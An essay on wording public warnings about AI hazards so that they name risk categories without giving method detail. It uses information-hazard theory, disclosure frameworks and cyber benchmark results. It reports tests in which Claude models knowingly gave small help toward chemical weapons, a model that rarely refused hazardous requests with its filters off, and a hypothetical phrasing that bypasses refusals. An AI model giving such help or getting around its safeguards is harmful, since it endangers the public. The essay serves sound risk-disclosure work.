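# Describing AI risk categories instead of attack methods in public warnings

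## What a public warning about an AI hazard contains

A public warning about an AI hazard is a statement, addressed to readers who cannot inspect the evidence, that an AI model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. Companies publish such warnings when they release a model, catch someone misusing one, or describe their risks to investors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued one in a February 2026 report on sabotage by AI models. It wrote that tests had found cases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supporting, "in small ways", "efforts toward chemical weapon development and other heinous crimes". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) took its headline from that sentence.

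A reader learns from the warning what kind of harm is at issue and which models Anthropic tested. Anthropic also said that the cases arose in certain settings where the model operates a computer, and that it regarded the help as small. The reader does not learn what the help consisted of, how often the models gave it, or whether it would have brought anyone closer to a weapon than a good library would. The phrase "other heinous crimes" could cover almost anything. Anthropic did call a risk in the same report low but not negligible, but according to Axios, that rating covered actions that models take largely on their own, with no malicious person behind them, so it probably does not apply to chemical weapons.

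### Five levels of detail

The words "chemical weapon development" are a category label that names a hazard class, a kind of harm considered apart from how someone would carry it out. Anthropic left out method detail, meaning the pathways, steps, materials, targets or prompts that would help someone do it. A warning can include more than a label without giving method detail, and its writer can choose from five levels of detail. The examples in the table are invented and concern an imaginary model.

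| Level of detail | What the writer adds | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | The kind of harm | "The model can help with breaking into computer networks." |
| Scope | Who could do it, with what outcome, on what evidence | "In our own tests, people with ordinary office skills got into small-business networks with the model's help; no outsider has repeated the tests." |
| Severity grade | A place on a stated scale | "We rate this hazard 3 on a scale from 0 to 4." |
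| Measured result | A test score and something to compare it with | "The model succeeded in 14 of 20 simulated intrusions; our previous model succeeded in 2, and professional testers in 16." |
| Method | The means of doing it | None. Text at this level would hold the steps, tools, targets or prompts themselves. |

Real warnings seldom follow these levels in order. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its opening in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, where OpenAI calls the two models "the most capable models we've released for cybersecurity tasks". This names a class of risk and ranks the models among one company's products, but it could be true even if every model in the series was weak. The severity grade comes later, where OpenAI determines that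 both models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had defined that grade, Critical, in *Path to Astra*, which gave it to the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra. The grade meant that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. The measured result came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the newer model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, although AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to pass the test.

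None of these statements contains a step that an attacker could follow, but some are much more useful than others to someone who runs a network. Skipping a level can also make a warning harder to understand. Near the top of its card for GPT-5.6, an earlier family of three models, OpenAI said it was treating all three as "High capability" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. A newcomer cannot tell from those words that High is one step below Critical rather than the top of the scale.

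### What an attacker can gain

A public warning about an AI hazard can go wrong by giving attackers something useful or by leaving honest readers unable to tell a serious hazard from a minor one.

Most of the vocabulary for the attacker's side comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Falsehoods do harm too, but he set them aside. He classified these hazards by their effect and also by the form in which the information travels. Among the effects, the one that matters most for a warning is what he called enemy hazard, where an opponent learns something and becomes a greater threat. He listed six forms, of which four bear on the wording of a warning:

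- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb.
- An idea hazard needs no specifics. For a suitably prepared developer, Bostrom argued, the bare idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be guidance enough, and the mere demonstration that such a bomb works can prompt others to try.
- An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker faces a "vast search task", and anyone who points to a potent option shortens it.
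- A template hazard arises when someone presents a pattern for others to copy. Bostrom's example is a bad role model, and he mentioned alongside it the processes and organisational structures that a rival firm might imitate.

Leaving out method detail removes the data hazard and most of the template hazard, since an account of how an attacker organised the work gives others a pattern to copy. Naming the class of risk can still carry idea and attention hazards, to a degree that depends on the class. Readers already knew that chemical weapons exist, so Anthropic's sentence carries almost no idea hazard. But an ill-intentioned reader may have learned from it that two particular models had gone along with requests involving chemical weapons.

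The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* advises against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, but accepts naming a model that has already been released publicly, since outside security experts can then help fix the fault. Anthropic's naming of two released models fits that advice.

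Almost any fact could conceivably help someone do harm, so Bostrom's broad definition sets no limit by itself. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a technical note from the research organisation RAND that has not been peer reviewed, defines a narrower category called the information hazard of concern. This is information that someone could misapply with little or no modification, posing a significant threat with broad consequences for public health, agriculture or national security. The name of a risk category would rarely qualify, because it gives an attacker nothing to modify or apply.

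Withholding information carries its own risk. Bostrom wrote that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He recalled the memoir *Spycatcher*, which he considered dull but which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A warning with obvious omissions could lead an attacker to the same conclusion. Bostrom expressly declined to estimate how common or serious any of the harms in his typology are, so it helps a writer notice a risk in a label but gives little help in weighing it.

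### What an honest reader needs

Telling a serious AI hazard from a minor one depends mostly on four concepts from AI model testing: uplift, threat model, baseline and capability threshold.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Researchers can measure it by giving two groups the same task, one with the model and the other with only the internet and textbooks, and comparing the results. A model may answer every question in a microbiology exam and still provide little uplift if a patient reader could have found the answers elsewhere. Readers cannot work out the uplift from Anthropic's sentence, because "in small ways" describes the help the models gave, and small help can matter a great deal to a person who lacks that one piece.

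In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a browser and run code, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. High meant that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. A reader who sees only the word "High" would not learn what it means or that OpenAI was uncertain.

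A threat model describes who might cause the harm, by what broad route, and which ability of the AI would help them. "A novice causes severe biological harm with a model's advice" is the beginning of one. The threat model changes what a test score implies, because a result that is alarming if the feared attacker is a lone amateur may hardly matter if the attacker is a state laboratory full of specialists. In some threat models, the AI itself is the actor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organized by threat model and begins with misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It gives its conclusions in graded terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which show readers how sure the company is.

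A baseline is the human or earlier-model result with which a test score is compared. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 on AISI's test would mean little if every model passed. Engadget reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and that GPT-6 Astra, the immediate predecessor, solved every run it finished, though more slowly and at greater cost. So the large improvement came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra is mainly faster and cheaper. Without the baselines, a reader would credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the whole improvement.

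Writers can also choose baselines that make a model look better. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's latest model, thezvi complained that Google switched between earlier Gemini models in its comparisons so that the new one always came out ahead. Google's safety and security report on the model is 217 pages long, yet he still found scores in it and "had no way to tell what they meant". He reads these documents for every major release, so inexperience is unlikely to be the reason.

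A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI calls two such levels High and Critical. Other developers have their own, with definitions that vary in precision. Readers learn little from a threshold without its definition. For example, Google wrote that the results of its red team, testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds", which readers could have guessed from the fact that Google launched the model.

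The Frontier Model Forum says that more detail increases trust in an evaluation and lets other researchers replicate it, but may also worsen information and attention hazards. It therefore recommends sharing some parts of a finding more widely than others. It would publish the human baseline, because readers need it and it probably adds no risk, but share fully specified threat models only with trusted experts. A public warning can therefore include the baseline with little added risk, but it should reduce the threat model to the actor, the outcome and a broad description of the route.

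Warnings are hardest to write when researchers find that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Forum then lets them withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish little beyond an overall risk level. Honest readers would have the fewest facts about the most worrying hazards, and would depend almost entirely on how well the writer worded the risk category and level.

### Who writes warnings and who reads them

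Developers write most of these warnings, for several audiences at once. Anthropic also warned investors when it filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The filing lists cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons alongside the chance of losing key staff. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Investors know this and may well discount the whole list, including the weapons risks.

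Outside evaluators often test AI models before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the launch. Its public summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), described the model's biological ability as high but not a distinct step up from earlier models. The summary also disclosed that an early version, tested with OpenAI's external filters switched off, had rarely refused one set of hazardous requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, and SecureBio published the summary on 2 December, by which time the disclosure was much less useful to an attacker.

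Academic and policy researchers, such as the RAND group, also write warnings and face the same choice about whether to publish what they find. Government agencies often relay evaluators' findings to ordinary readers. After AISI's test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Peter Haigh, a senior official there, said that none of the advice was new and only the urgency had changed. Businesses could act on the advice without knowing how the model got in.

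Journalists reword the warnings that others write, and most of the public probably sees only the journalists' version. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, in which "for" suggests a purpose that the quoted phrase does not.

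## Sorting a finding into what is published and what is withheld

The writer of a warning usually has far more material than will fit in it, including test scores, transcripts, notes on what the testers tried, and sometimes a working demonstration. Few findings are dangerous in every detail, so it makes sense to decide fact by fact what to publish instead of publishing or withholding each finding as a whole.

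The writer lists every fact in the finding, then asks whether each one would shorten a step that holds attackers back and whether an attacker could already find it easily. Depending on the answers, the writer publishes the fact, shares it with a restricted group of outsiders such as government testers, or keeps it private between the developer and whoever has to fix the problem.

A step holds attackers back if people who try it often fail or lose a lot of time, and which steps do so depends on the threat model. The information's value to defenders also matters. Lewis (2019), in *Information hazards in biotechnology*, recommends asking how much a piece of information would help good actors as well as bad ones, and then releasing it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. The clearest example is describing a flaw only to the people who can repair it.

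Many public facts are obscure, which makes it hard to judge how easy a fact is to find. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, tell newcomers to the field that they can generally discuss what is already well known, but should be careful about amplifying public facts that few people have noticed. Atanda and colleagues, researchers at RAND, report that al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The publications helped him even though they were open to anyone.

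Publishing a dangerous finding early can add risk even if it would become common knowledge anyway, though people sometimes cite the fact that it may be widely known in ten years as a reason to publish now. Bakerlee and Alexanian give a hypothetical example of a new weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that the world will discover and discuss in year 10 if nobody publishes it sooner. Publishing it today would increase the time people live with the known design from 20 years to 30. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to exposure, the design would then add 7.5% instead of 5%.

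The two describe the result as adding 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, which overstates it. The increase is 2.5% of the total risk, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would become 10.25%. That is still a large increase for one disclosure. The calculation also leaves out what defenders could do with ten years' notice. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect they could do little about many biological threats, which are much harder to patch than software, so the same calculation would give a different result for a software flaw.

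A hypothetical trial illustrates how to sort a finding. A developer gives 60 people without biology training a written planning task that stands in for a hard stage of weapons work. Thirty use the developer's unreleased model and thirty use only the internet. Expert judges accept 12 plans from the model group and 4 from the internet group. They also accept 18 plans from 30 trained biologists who worked without the model. During the trial, a tester discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets around the model's refusals.

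| Fact | Would it shorten a hard step? | Is it already easy to find? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard class, biological weapons assistance | No | Yes | Public |
| The design of the trial | No | Yes, it is a common design | Public |
| The scores: 12, 4 and 18 out of 30 | Hardly | No | Public |
| The limits: plans on paper, no laboratory work | No | No | Public |
| The stage at which novices gained most | Yes, it shows where to ask for help | No | Restricted |
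| The full task and marking scheme | Yes | In scattered pieces | Restricted |
| The model's answers | Yes | In scattered pieces | Private |
| The phrasing that defeats the refusals | Yes | No | Private |
| The model's name | Only next to the fact above | Not yet | Depends on the result |

The hazard class is published because everyone has heard of biological weapons, but for a little-known class, the name itself might be dangerous. The last row shows why the writer has to reread all the material chosen for publication after sorting it. The model's name is harmless next to the trial design, but if it appears next to a statement that someone has bypassed the refusals, an attacker would learn which product to try.

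### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Influenza research produced the best-known attempt to publish a dangerous conclusion without its method, and the experts who recommended it changed their minds within four months. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that people could misuse. In December 2011, the board recommended withholding key details of both studies, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

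NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the board asked the journals to publish the conclusion of these experiments but leave out whatever would directly enable misuse. Until the experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so the conclusion alone was an important warning of a possible pandemic. The board feared that the details would let others make the virus.

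In February 2012 the two teams presented unpublished data and clarified several points at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, behind closed doors, and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further corrections.

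The majority now thought that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. New information from the field suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines to prepare. The board also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and would cooperate less. It still thought the papers could be misused and said that Fouchier should add nothing that would help someone build a virus with both properties. The six dissenters found the same revised paper "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that existing surveillance systems could make much use of the mutations soon. In April, according to Medical Xpress (2012), Francis Collins, the director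 of the US National Institutes of Health, announced that full publication could go ahead.

Eighteen experts had access to the manuscript, the researchers and a classified briefing, and they still split 12 to 6 on whether the paper shortened a hard step. A developer's safety team working to a launch date is unlikely to do better. The sequence of events does favour withholding first, because the board could release in March what it had withheld in December, but it could not have taken back details already published.

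The board also found that it had no channel for sharing the withheld part, so cutting the methods meant withholding them from health officials too. It called for a secure way to give sensitive results to people with a legitimate need for them, and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. This is probably less of a problem for writers of AI warnings, because few of their readers could make good use of the prompts that make a model misbehave. But the people who repair models do need those prompts, so the withheld material is useful only if someone has arranged in advance who will receive it.

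### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a list of what to disclose from tests of what AI models can do in biology. It divides the contents of a test report into 18 items, each with a default audience: the public, trusted networks (government agencies, other developers, selected researchers) or a private circle of those responsible for the model's safety. For eight of the items, the Forum notes that the audience depends on the results. In the table, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions.

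| Item | Default audience | What the Forum recommends | Depends on results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | State it, minus any hazardous part of the threat model | No |
| Scientific domain | Public | Name biology, and perhaps a sub-field such as virology | No |
| High-level methods | Public | Say whether it was a benchmark, red-teaming or a controlled trial | No |
| Methods of public benchmarks | Public | Give them in full | No |
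| Participants | Public | Describe their training in biology and experience with the model | No |
| Models tested | Public | Name them | Yes |
| Example tasks | Public | Show harmless ones | Yes |
| Method of analysis | Public | Give enough for others to check the numbers | Yes |
| Key findings | Public | Give accuracy and overall risk level, before and after safeguards | Yes |
| Public benchmark results | Public | Give them in full | No |
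| Limitations | Public | Admit weak statistics, biased data and doubts about how far the result carries over | No |
| Full threat models | Trusted networks | Share less as the possible harm grows | Yes |
| In-depth methods | Trusted networks | Include sensitive or proprietary test material | No |
| Detailed interpretation | Trusted networks | Explain what the results imply for real harm | Yes |
| Model enhancements | Trusted networks | Describe the tools or extra training that testers added | Yes |
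| Specific vulnerabilities | Private | Tell those who can act on them | Yes |
| Training data | Private | Keep back the data used to improve biology scores | No |
| Private datasets | Private | Share with developers, evaluators or security agencies that need them | No |

Applying this to the invented trial gives nearly the same sorting as the two questions did. The Forum specifically says that studies measuring uplift, as this trial does, should not make their detailed methods public. An evaluator can publish one example question from a benchmark if they remove hazardous words, such as the name of a virus.

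A fully specified threat model is close to a plan, and for the most severe threats the Frontier Model Forum would keep it mostly private even within trusted networks. Vulnerabilities stay private because they identify a particular model and a way to exploit it. Trusted networks can be told that some model is exploitable if both the model and the method are left out. The Forum also allows wider sharing once the developer has patched the flaw, or after a set time such as 12 months.

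The experts whom the Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish model enhancements. Many wanted them public, since readers cannot interpret a score without knowing how much effort the testers put into getting it. Others feared that publishing them would point attackers to capabilities that a little extra work can bring out of a model. As a compromise, the Forum suggests telling the public how many hours the testers spent, or that they gave the model tools, and sharing the rest with trusted experts.

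The tested model's name is the clearest example of an item whose publication depends on the results. If the model did badly on a biology test, publishing its name helps other researchers repeat the work and does no harm. If the test revealed an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risk, the Frontier Model Forum advises against naming the model. In the invented trial, the developer would withhold the name and scores until it had closed the gap in the model's refusals, and could then publish both.

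The Forum is less clear about models already on the market. Elsewhere it recommends naming them, but this rule about exploitable weaknesses makes no exception for them. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a product with millions of users could cite either passage.

If developers name their models whenever results are reassuring and omit the names when they are not, readers can infer a bad result from a missing name. The Forum does not discuss this problem. A developer could reduce it by deciding in advance what it will publish and when, and by delaying good and bad results equally. Some experts the Forum cites instead want more openness whenever a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and if it is true, the evidence for it gives attackers little help.

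Some unmarked items can also be withheld or blurred. According to the Forum's footnotes, evaluators may keep the biological sub-field private after some results and may describe the participants less precisely. The list is based on the thinking of member firms whose models are under test, and these firms have commercial as well as security reasons for secrecy. The Forum openly lists proprietary concerns among the grounds for withholding training data. A reader who finds an item missing cannot tell which kind of reason led to the omission. A separate reporting standard, STREAM, covers how to present the test results themselves.

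### Scoring a finding with RAND's framework

The Forum leaves the hardest decisions to the evaluators' judgement. Atanda and colleagues try to add some structure to that kind of judgement with a framework made up of a two-part form and a scoring grid. They wrote it for research projects at RAND's biosecurity centre, including work on AI in biology.

The lead researcher fills in the first part while drafting the proposal, which takes under half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known kind or make an existing one worse. Only those who answer yes complete the rest of that part, where they describe the information, the harm, who might exploit it, the likely severity, how they would reduce the risk, and the benefits that would be lost if the research were not done or published. The second part has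 16 questions, takes about an hour and is due within eight weeks of the project's start and before its midpoint. The team repeats both parts before publication to catch unforeseen hazards.

This timing answers NSABB's complaint after the flu papers that people should identify such problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready for a journal. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has since written guidance for research funders. HSToday reports that under the guidance, funders would review safety and security before they pay for a project, and only for proposals that have already shown high scientific value.

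The scores come from the second part of the form. Four questions cover how likely a harm is, rated from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly") on a scale Atanda and colleagues adapted from a standard for US intelligence analysts. Four more cover its consequences, rated from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages each set and converts the two averages into what the researchers call anchored scores, which together determine the risk group on a five-by-five grid.

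Suppose the team behind the invented trial enters 2, 3, 3 and 4 for likelihood, because a novice could use the model's help but would still face laboratory work that nobody tested. For consequences it enters 1, 2, 2 and 3, since the company can see requests to its model and cut off a customer who misuses it. The averages are 3 and 2. If the anchored scores are the same, the finding falls in the intermediate group, and the recommendation is to publish the results without hazardous information such as the methodology and sensitive datasets. This agrees with the sorting by separate facts but is much coarser, because the grid rates the finding as a whole and the team still has to work out which sentences to cut.

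Atanda and colleagues refer to three categories of risk in one chapter and four in their summary. The counts differ because their tables have four risk groups but only three outcome labels.

| Risk group | Label for the outcome | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No disclosure risks | Proceed, with no restriction |
| Intermediate | Some disclosure risks | Proceed, but publish without the hazardous information |
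| High | Major disclosure risks | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Major disclosure risks | Do not conduct the research |

A reader told only that a project carries "major" disclosure risks cannot tell whether the team should share its results quietly or should never have started the project. A writer who uses this scheme for an AI warning would do better to state the risk group.

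The grid works worst for unlikely catastrophes, the subject of many AI warnings. Atanda and colleagues point out that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can get the same score. For a harm that would kill a million people, the first means 100 expected deaths and the second 10,000. They advise special care when scoring these risks, and suggest calculating expected harm directly and comparing it with that of other severe, unlikely events.

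The consequence score is also a problem, because it comes from a section of the form on subjects such as preventing misuse, detecting it early and tracing who did it. The researchers concede that these may be beyond the lead researcher's expertise, and accept "I don't know" as an answer. They expect the organisation's leaders to look at those answers more closely. Leaders can also call in a review board that includes outside experts, although the final decision stays inside the centre. The researchers tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on RAND projects, but report no figures on whether two teams would score the same project alike. Those figures would be especially useful given the 12-to-6 split in the bird flu vote.

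### The objection that secrecy breeds deference

However carefully insiders sort their findings, everyone else has to take their word for what they withheld. Some people who work in biosecurity think this has already damaged the field. *Anonymous answers*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects the views of eleven unnamed experts. One said that a few people had used concerns about information hazards to accumulate "a great deal of power and influence". This expert had watched the same people reason about subjects where outsiders could check them, and thought they made too many mistakes to deserve that much trust. The expert added that their threat models probably contained severe errors, but nobody could point them out without seeing the models.

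Another of the eleven, on entering the field, found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem because people would not spell it out. This expert thinks secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and makes outsiders doubt that the worries are justified at all. A third said the government gives the people who check synthetic DNA orders only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, so they do not know everything they should be looking for.

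Bakerlee and Alexanian raise a version of this objection themselves and begin their reply with "Agreed, it's awful." They accept that caution makes it harder to coordinate, to think of new ideas and to learn the field. But they think even the best balance between openness and secrecy would be frustrating, so frustration does not prove the present balance is wrong. They also doubt that much is lost, because in their experience people can decide what to work on by studying historical weapons programmes and seldom need the mechanics of some speculative future threat. Their advice is for beginners in reading groups, and they say the case changes for someone in a good position to use the information.

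That reply justifies secrecy about ideas better than it justifies secrecy about evidence. A student choosing a career can learn enough from the history of the Soviet weapons programme, but a reader who wants to know whether a company is right about its new model needs evidence about that model, which the company holds.

Other experts in the 80,000 Hours collection respond to the objection by proposing options between telling everyone and telling no one. One would give national security officials a factual, detailed account and the wider biosecurity community a more generic one, and might leave malicious use out of public communication. The expert most worried about publicity would disclose information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the intended audience. The editors chose the eleven experts because they trusted them, so the collection shows the range of opinion but cannot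 show which view is most common.

For a warning about an AI model, restricted sharing partly answers the objection that readers must trust the company selling the model, provided the outsiders who see the withheld facts can speak publicly about them. SecureBio did so in its public summary on GPT-6.2 Astra, which let readers rely on its account as well as the company's. A developer can also state which kinds of fact it withheld and who has seen them, for example that it gave the prompts to two government institutes. This carries little risk once the flaw is fixed, but while the flaw is still open, attackers can learn from the statement that working prompts exist.

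## How much the name of a hazard class gives away

The hazard class in the invented trial was safe to publish because it was familiar. How much a less familiar name would help an attacker depends on how many possibilities the attacker would otherwise have to work through and how much time or money each attempt takes.

### A label as a shortcut in a search

An attacker may believe that a program has a security flaw without knowing what kind. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness classes that security researchers use to sort flaws, has fewer than 1,000 entries. If every entry were equally likely, learning the right one would cut the search to about a thousandth of its size. That provides about 10 bits of information, because each bit halves the number of possibilities. More generally, learning something to which the attacker had given probability p provides log2(1/p)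 bits.

A class name can supply at most ten bits on average, and real names supply less because some flaws are far more common than others. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sorts 110 flaws in web applications into 17 types, the most common of which covers 19 flaws. Learning the type of a flaw picked at random from that set supplies about 3.7 bits, compared with 4.1 if all the types were equally common. A single unexpected name can supply more than the average. An attacker who thought a class had only a 1 in 10,000 chance gets about 13 bits from hearing it named.

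An attacker with enough money can try every class without the label. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 real software flaws. An agent is a program in which a model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. One agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model, ran up about $123 in model fees searching for the flaws without hints, or roughly $3 a flaw. At that price, searching a program once for each of 1,000 classes would cost about $3,000. The 40 flaws fall into only 27 classes, so an attacker who guessed which 27 to try would pay about $80 per program.

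For an attacker who can search for every kind of flaw, the name of the hazard class saves time and money but does not expose any flaw that a full search would miss. This holds only if the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. This is usually easy in software, because the intruder either gets in or does not.

Warnings about AI models use far fewer category names than the CWE list contains. Naming one of eight hazard classes gives readers at most 3 bits of information on average, and readers learn less from "biological weapons" or "computer intrusion" because they already expect those classes.

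### What agents do with a hint

In an early test, reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and two colleagues had a GPT-4 agent try to exploit 15 publicly known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given each flaw's public description and 7% without it. Such descriptions usually cover the type of flaw, its location and its cause, so the test could not show which part had helped.

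Zhang and colleagues tested how well eight agents could find 40 flaws when given different amounts of information. The flaws came from 25 open-source systems, and each had earned the person who reported it a reward of between $10 and $30,485. Every agent received the code and a running copy of the system. In addition, it received either nothing, the weakness class, the class plus the title of the original report, or the full report. To get credit for finding a flaw, an agent had up to three attempts to write an attack that worked on the vulnerable version and failed on a repaired one.

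With no hint, the best of the eight agents, Codex CLI with o3, found 12.5% of the flaws, and two agents found none. With the full report, the agents exploited between 32.5% and 67.5%. Codex CLI with o3 rose to 47.5%, while an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 5% to 67.5%. The agents with the full report also received a script that checked whether their attack had worked, so part of the increase did not come from information about the flaw.

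The weakness class falls between these extremes, and knowing it helped the agents only modestly. The rewards attached to the flaws that the eight agents found totaled $9,700 with no hint and $18,705 when the agents knew the class. Zhang and colleagues count a flaw again for each agent that finds it, and one flaw with a large reward can raise the total a lot, so the number of flaws found may not have doubled. With no hint, the eight agents had only 13 successes out of a possible 320.

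In an appendix, the researchers drew 10,000 resamples of the systems and their flaws to estimate how much each agent's success rate would vary if they had picked a different set. With no hint, apparently only Codex CLI with o3 had a rate clearly above zero. (The appendix also lists the GPT-4.1 agent as an exception, which must be a slip, since that agent found nothing.) With the class named, two of the eight agents had rates clearly above zero, and the researchers could not distinguish the other six from zero. With the title as well, all eight were clearly above zero.

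A report title typically names the product and what the flaw lets someone do, which is more than a category label should contain. One title also included the flaw's public catalogue number. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the number to find the official notice online and then exploited the flaw. A warning that omits every technical detail can therefore still lead a reader to all of them if it includes a catalogue number, a product name or a distinctive project name.

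The agents in BountyBench date from 2025 and are far weaker than current ones. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues tested six newer systems on the 110 web flaws mentioned above, which are spread over 15 applications. With no hint, a system received only the application's address. The next setting also identified the vulnerable pages, and the last added the type of flaw on each page. The table shows how many flaws each system found in at least one of three attempts.

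| System | No hint | Vulnerable pages named | Pages and flaw types named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 52 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29 | 38 | 42 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 23 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 | 33 | 48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17 | 29 | 28 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 9 | 20 | 19 |

On average, knowing the location raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, and also knowing the type raised it by about 3 more. Three of the six systems, including GPT-5.5, the strongest, found fewer flaws after learning the types. Those losses are probably noise, since the same system often found different flaws from one attempt to the next. Liu and colleagues never gave the type without the location, so the 3 points measure how much a class name helps an attacker who already knows where to look, and the name alone could help more or less than that.

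They also tested the systems inside eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. A map of the network did not change the average success rate, but adding details of the known weaknesses on particular machines raised it by 13 points. Weaknesses this specific count as method detail, and no public warning about an AI model should include them.

### Stronger models need the hint less and use it better

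The class name gives little help to a searcher too weak to act on it, as with most of the agents in BountyBench. It should also give little help to one strong enough to find the flaw unaided, so searchers in between should benefit most. The last two columns of the table loosely fit this pattern, since DeepSeek and Qwen gained most from the flaw types while the strongest system and the two weakest gained nothing. This is weak evidence, though, because the table covers only six systems and the scores are noisy.

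*CyberGym* is a larger set of 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, arranged in four levels:

- At level 0 the agent has only the vulnerable code.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words, that gives its approximate location, type and cause.
- Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashes.
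- Level 3 adds the published repair.

An agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws without the description (level 0), 9.4% with it (level 1), and a much larger share still at levels 2 and 3. The description may help less with flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Of 142 such flaws, the agent reproduced 5 without the description and 8 with it.

These figures also make a hint look more useful than it would be to many real attackers. At level 0, an agent got credit only for finding the one flaw on record, even if it found another just as serious that a real intruder could use. Wang and colleagues also let agents search, without hints, for any flaw in the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws, and the stronger GPT-5 found 22.

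By November 2026 the success rate with the description was much higher. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) ran GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on all 1,507 tasks at level 1, and it passed 85.3%. GLM-5.3 had four hours per task and a different agent program, so the result is not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's. It is still fair to say that a description of two dozen words, useless to most agents in 2025, is now often enough for an agent to produce a working demonstration of the flaw. Ding and Wu did not test level 0, so their result doesn't show how many of those flaws GLM-5.3 would have found without the description.

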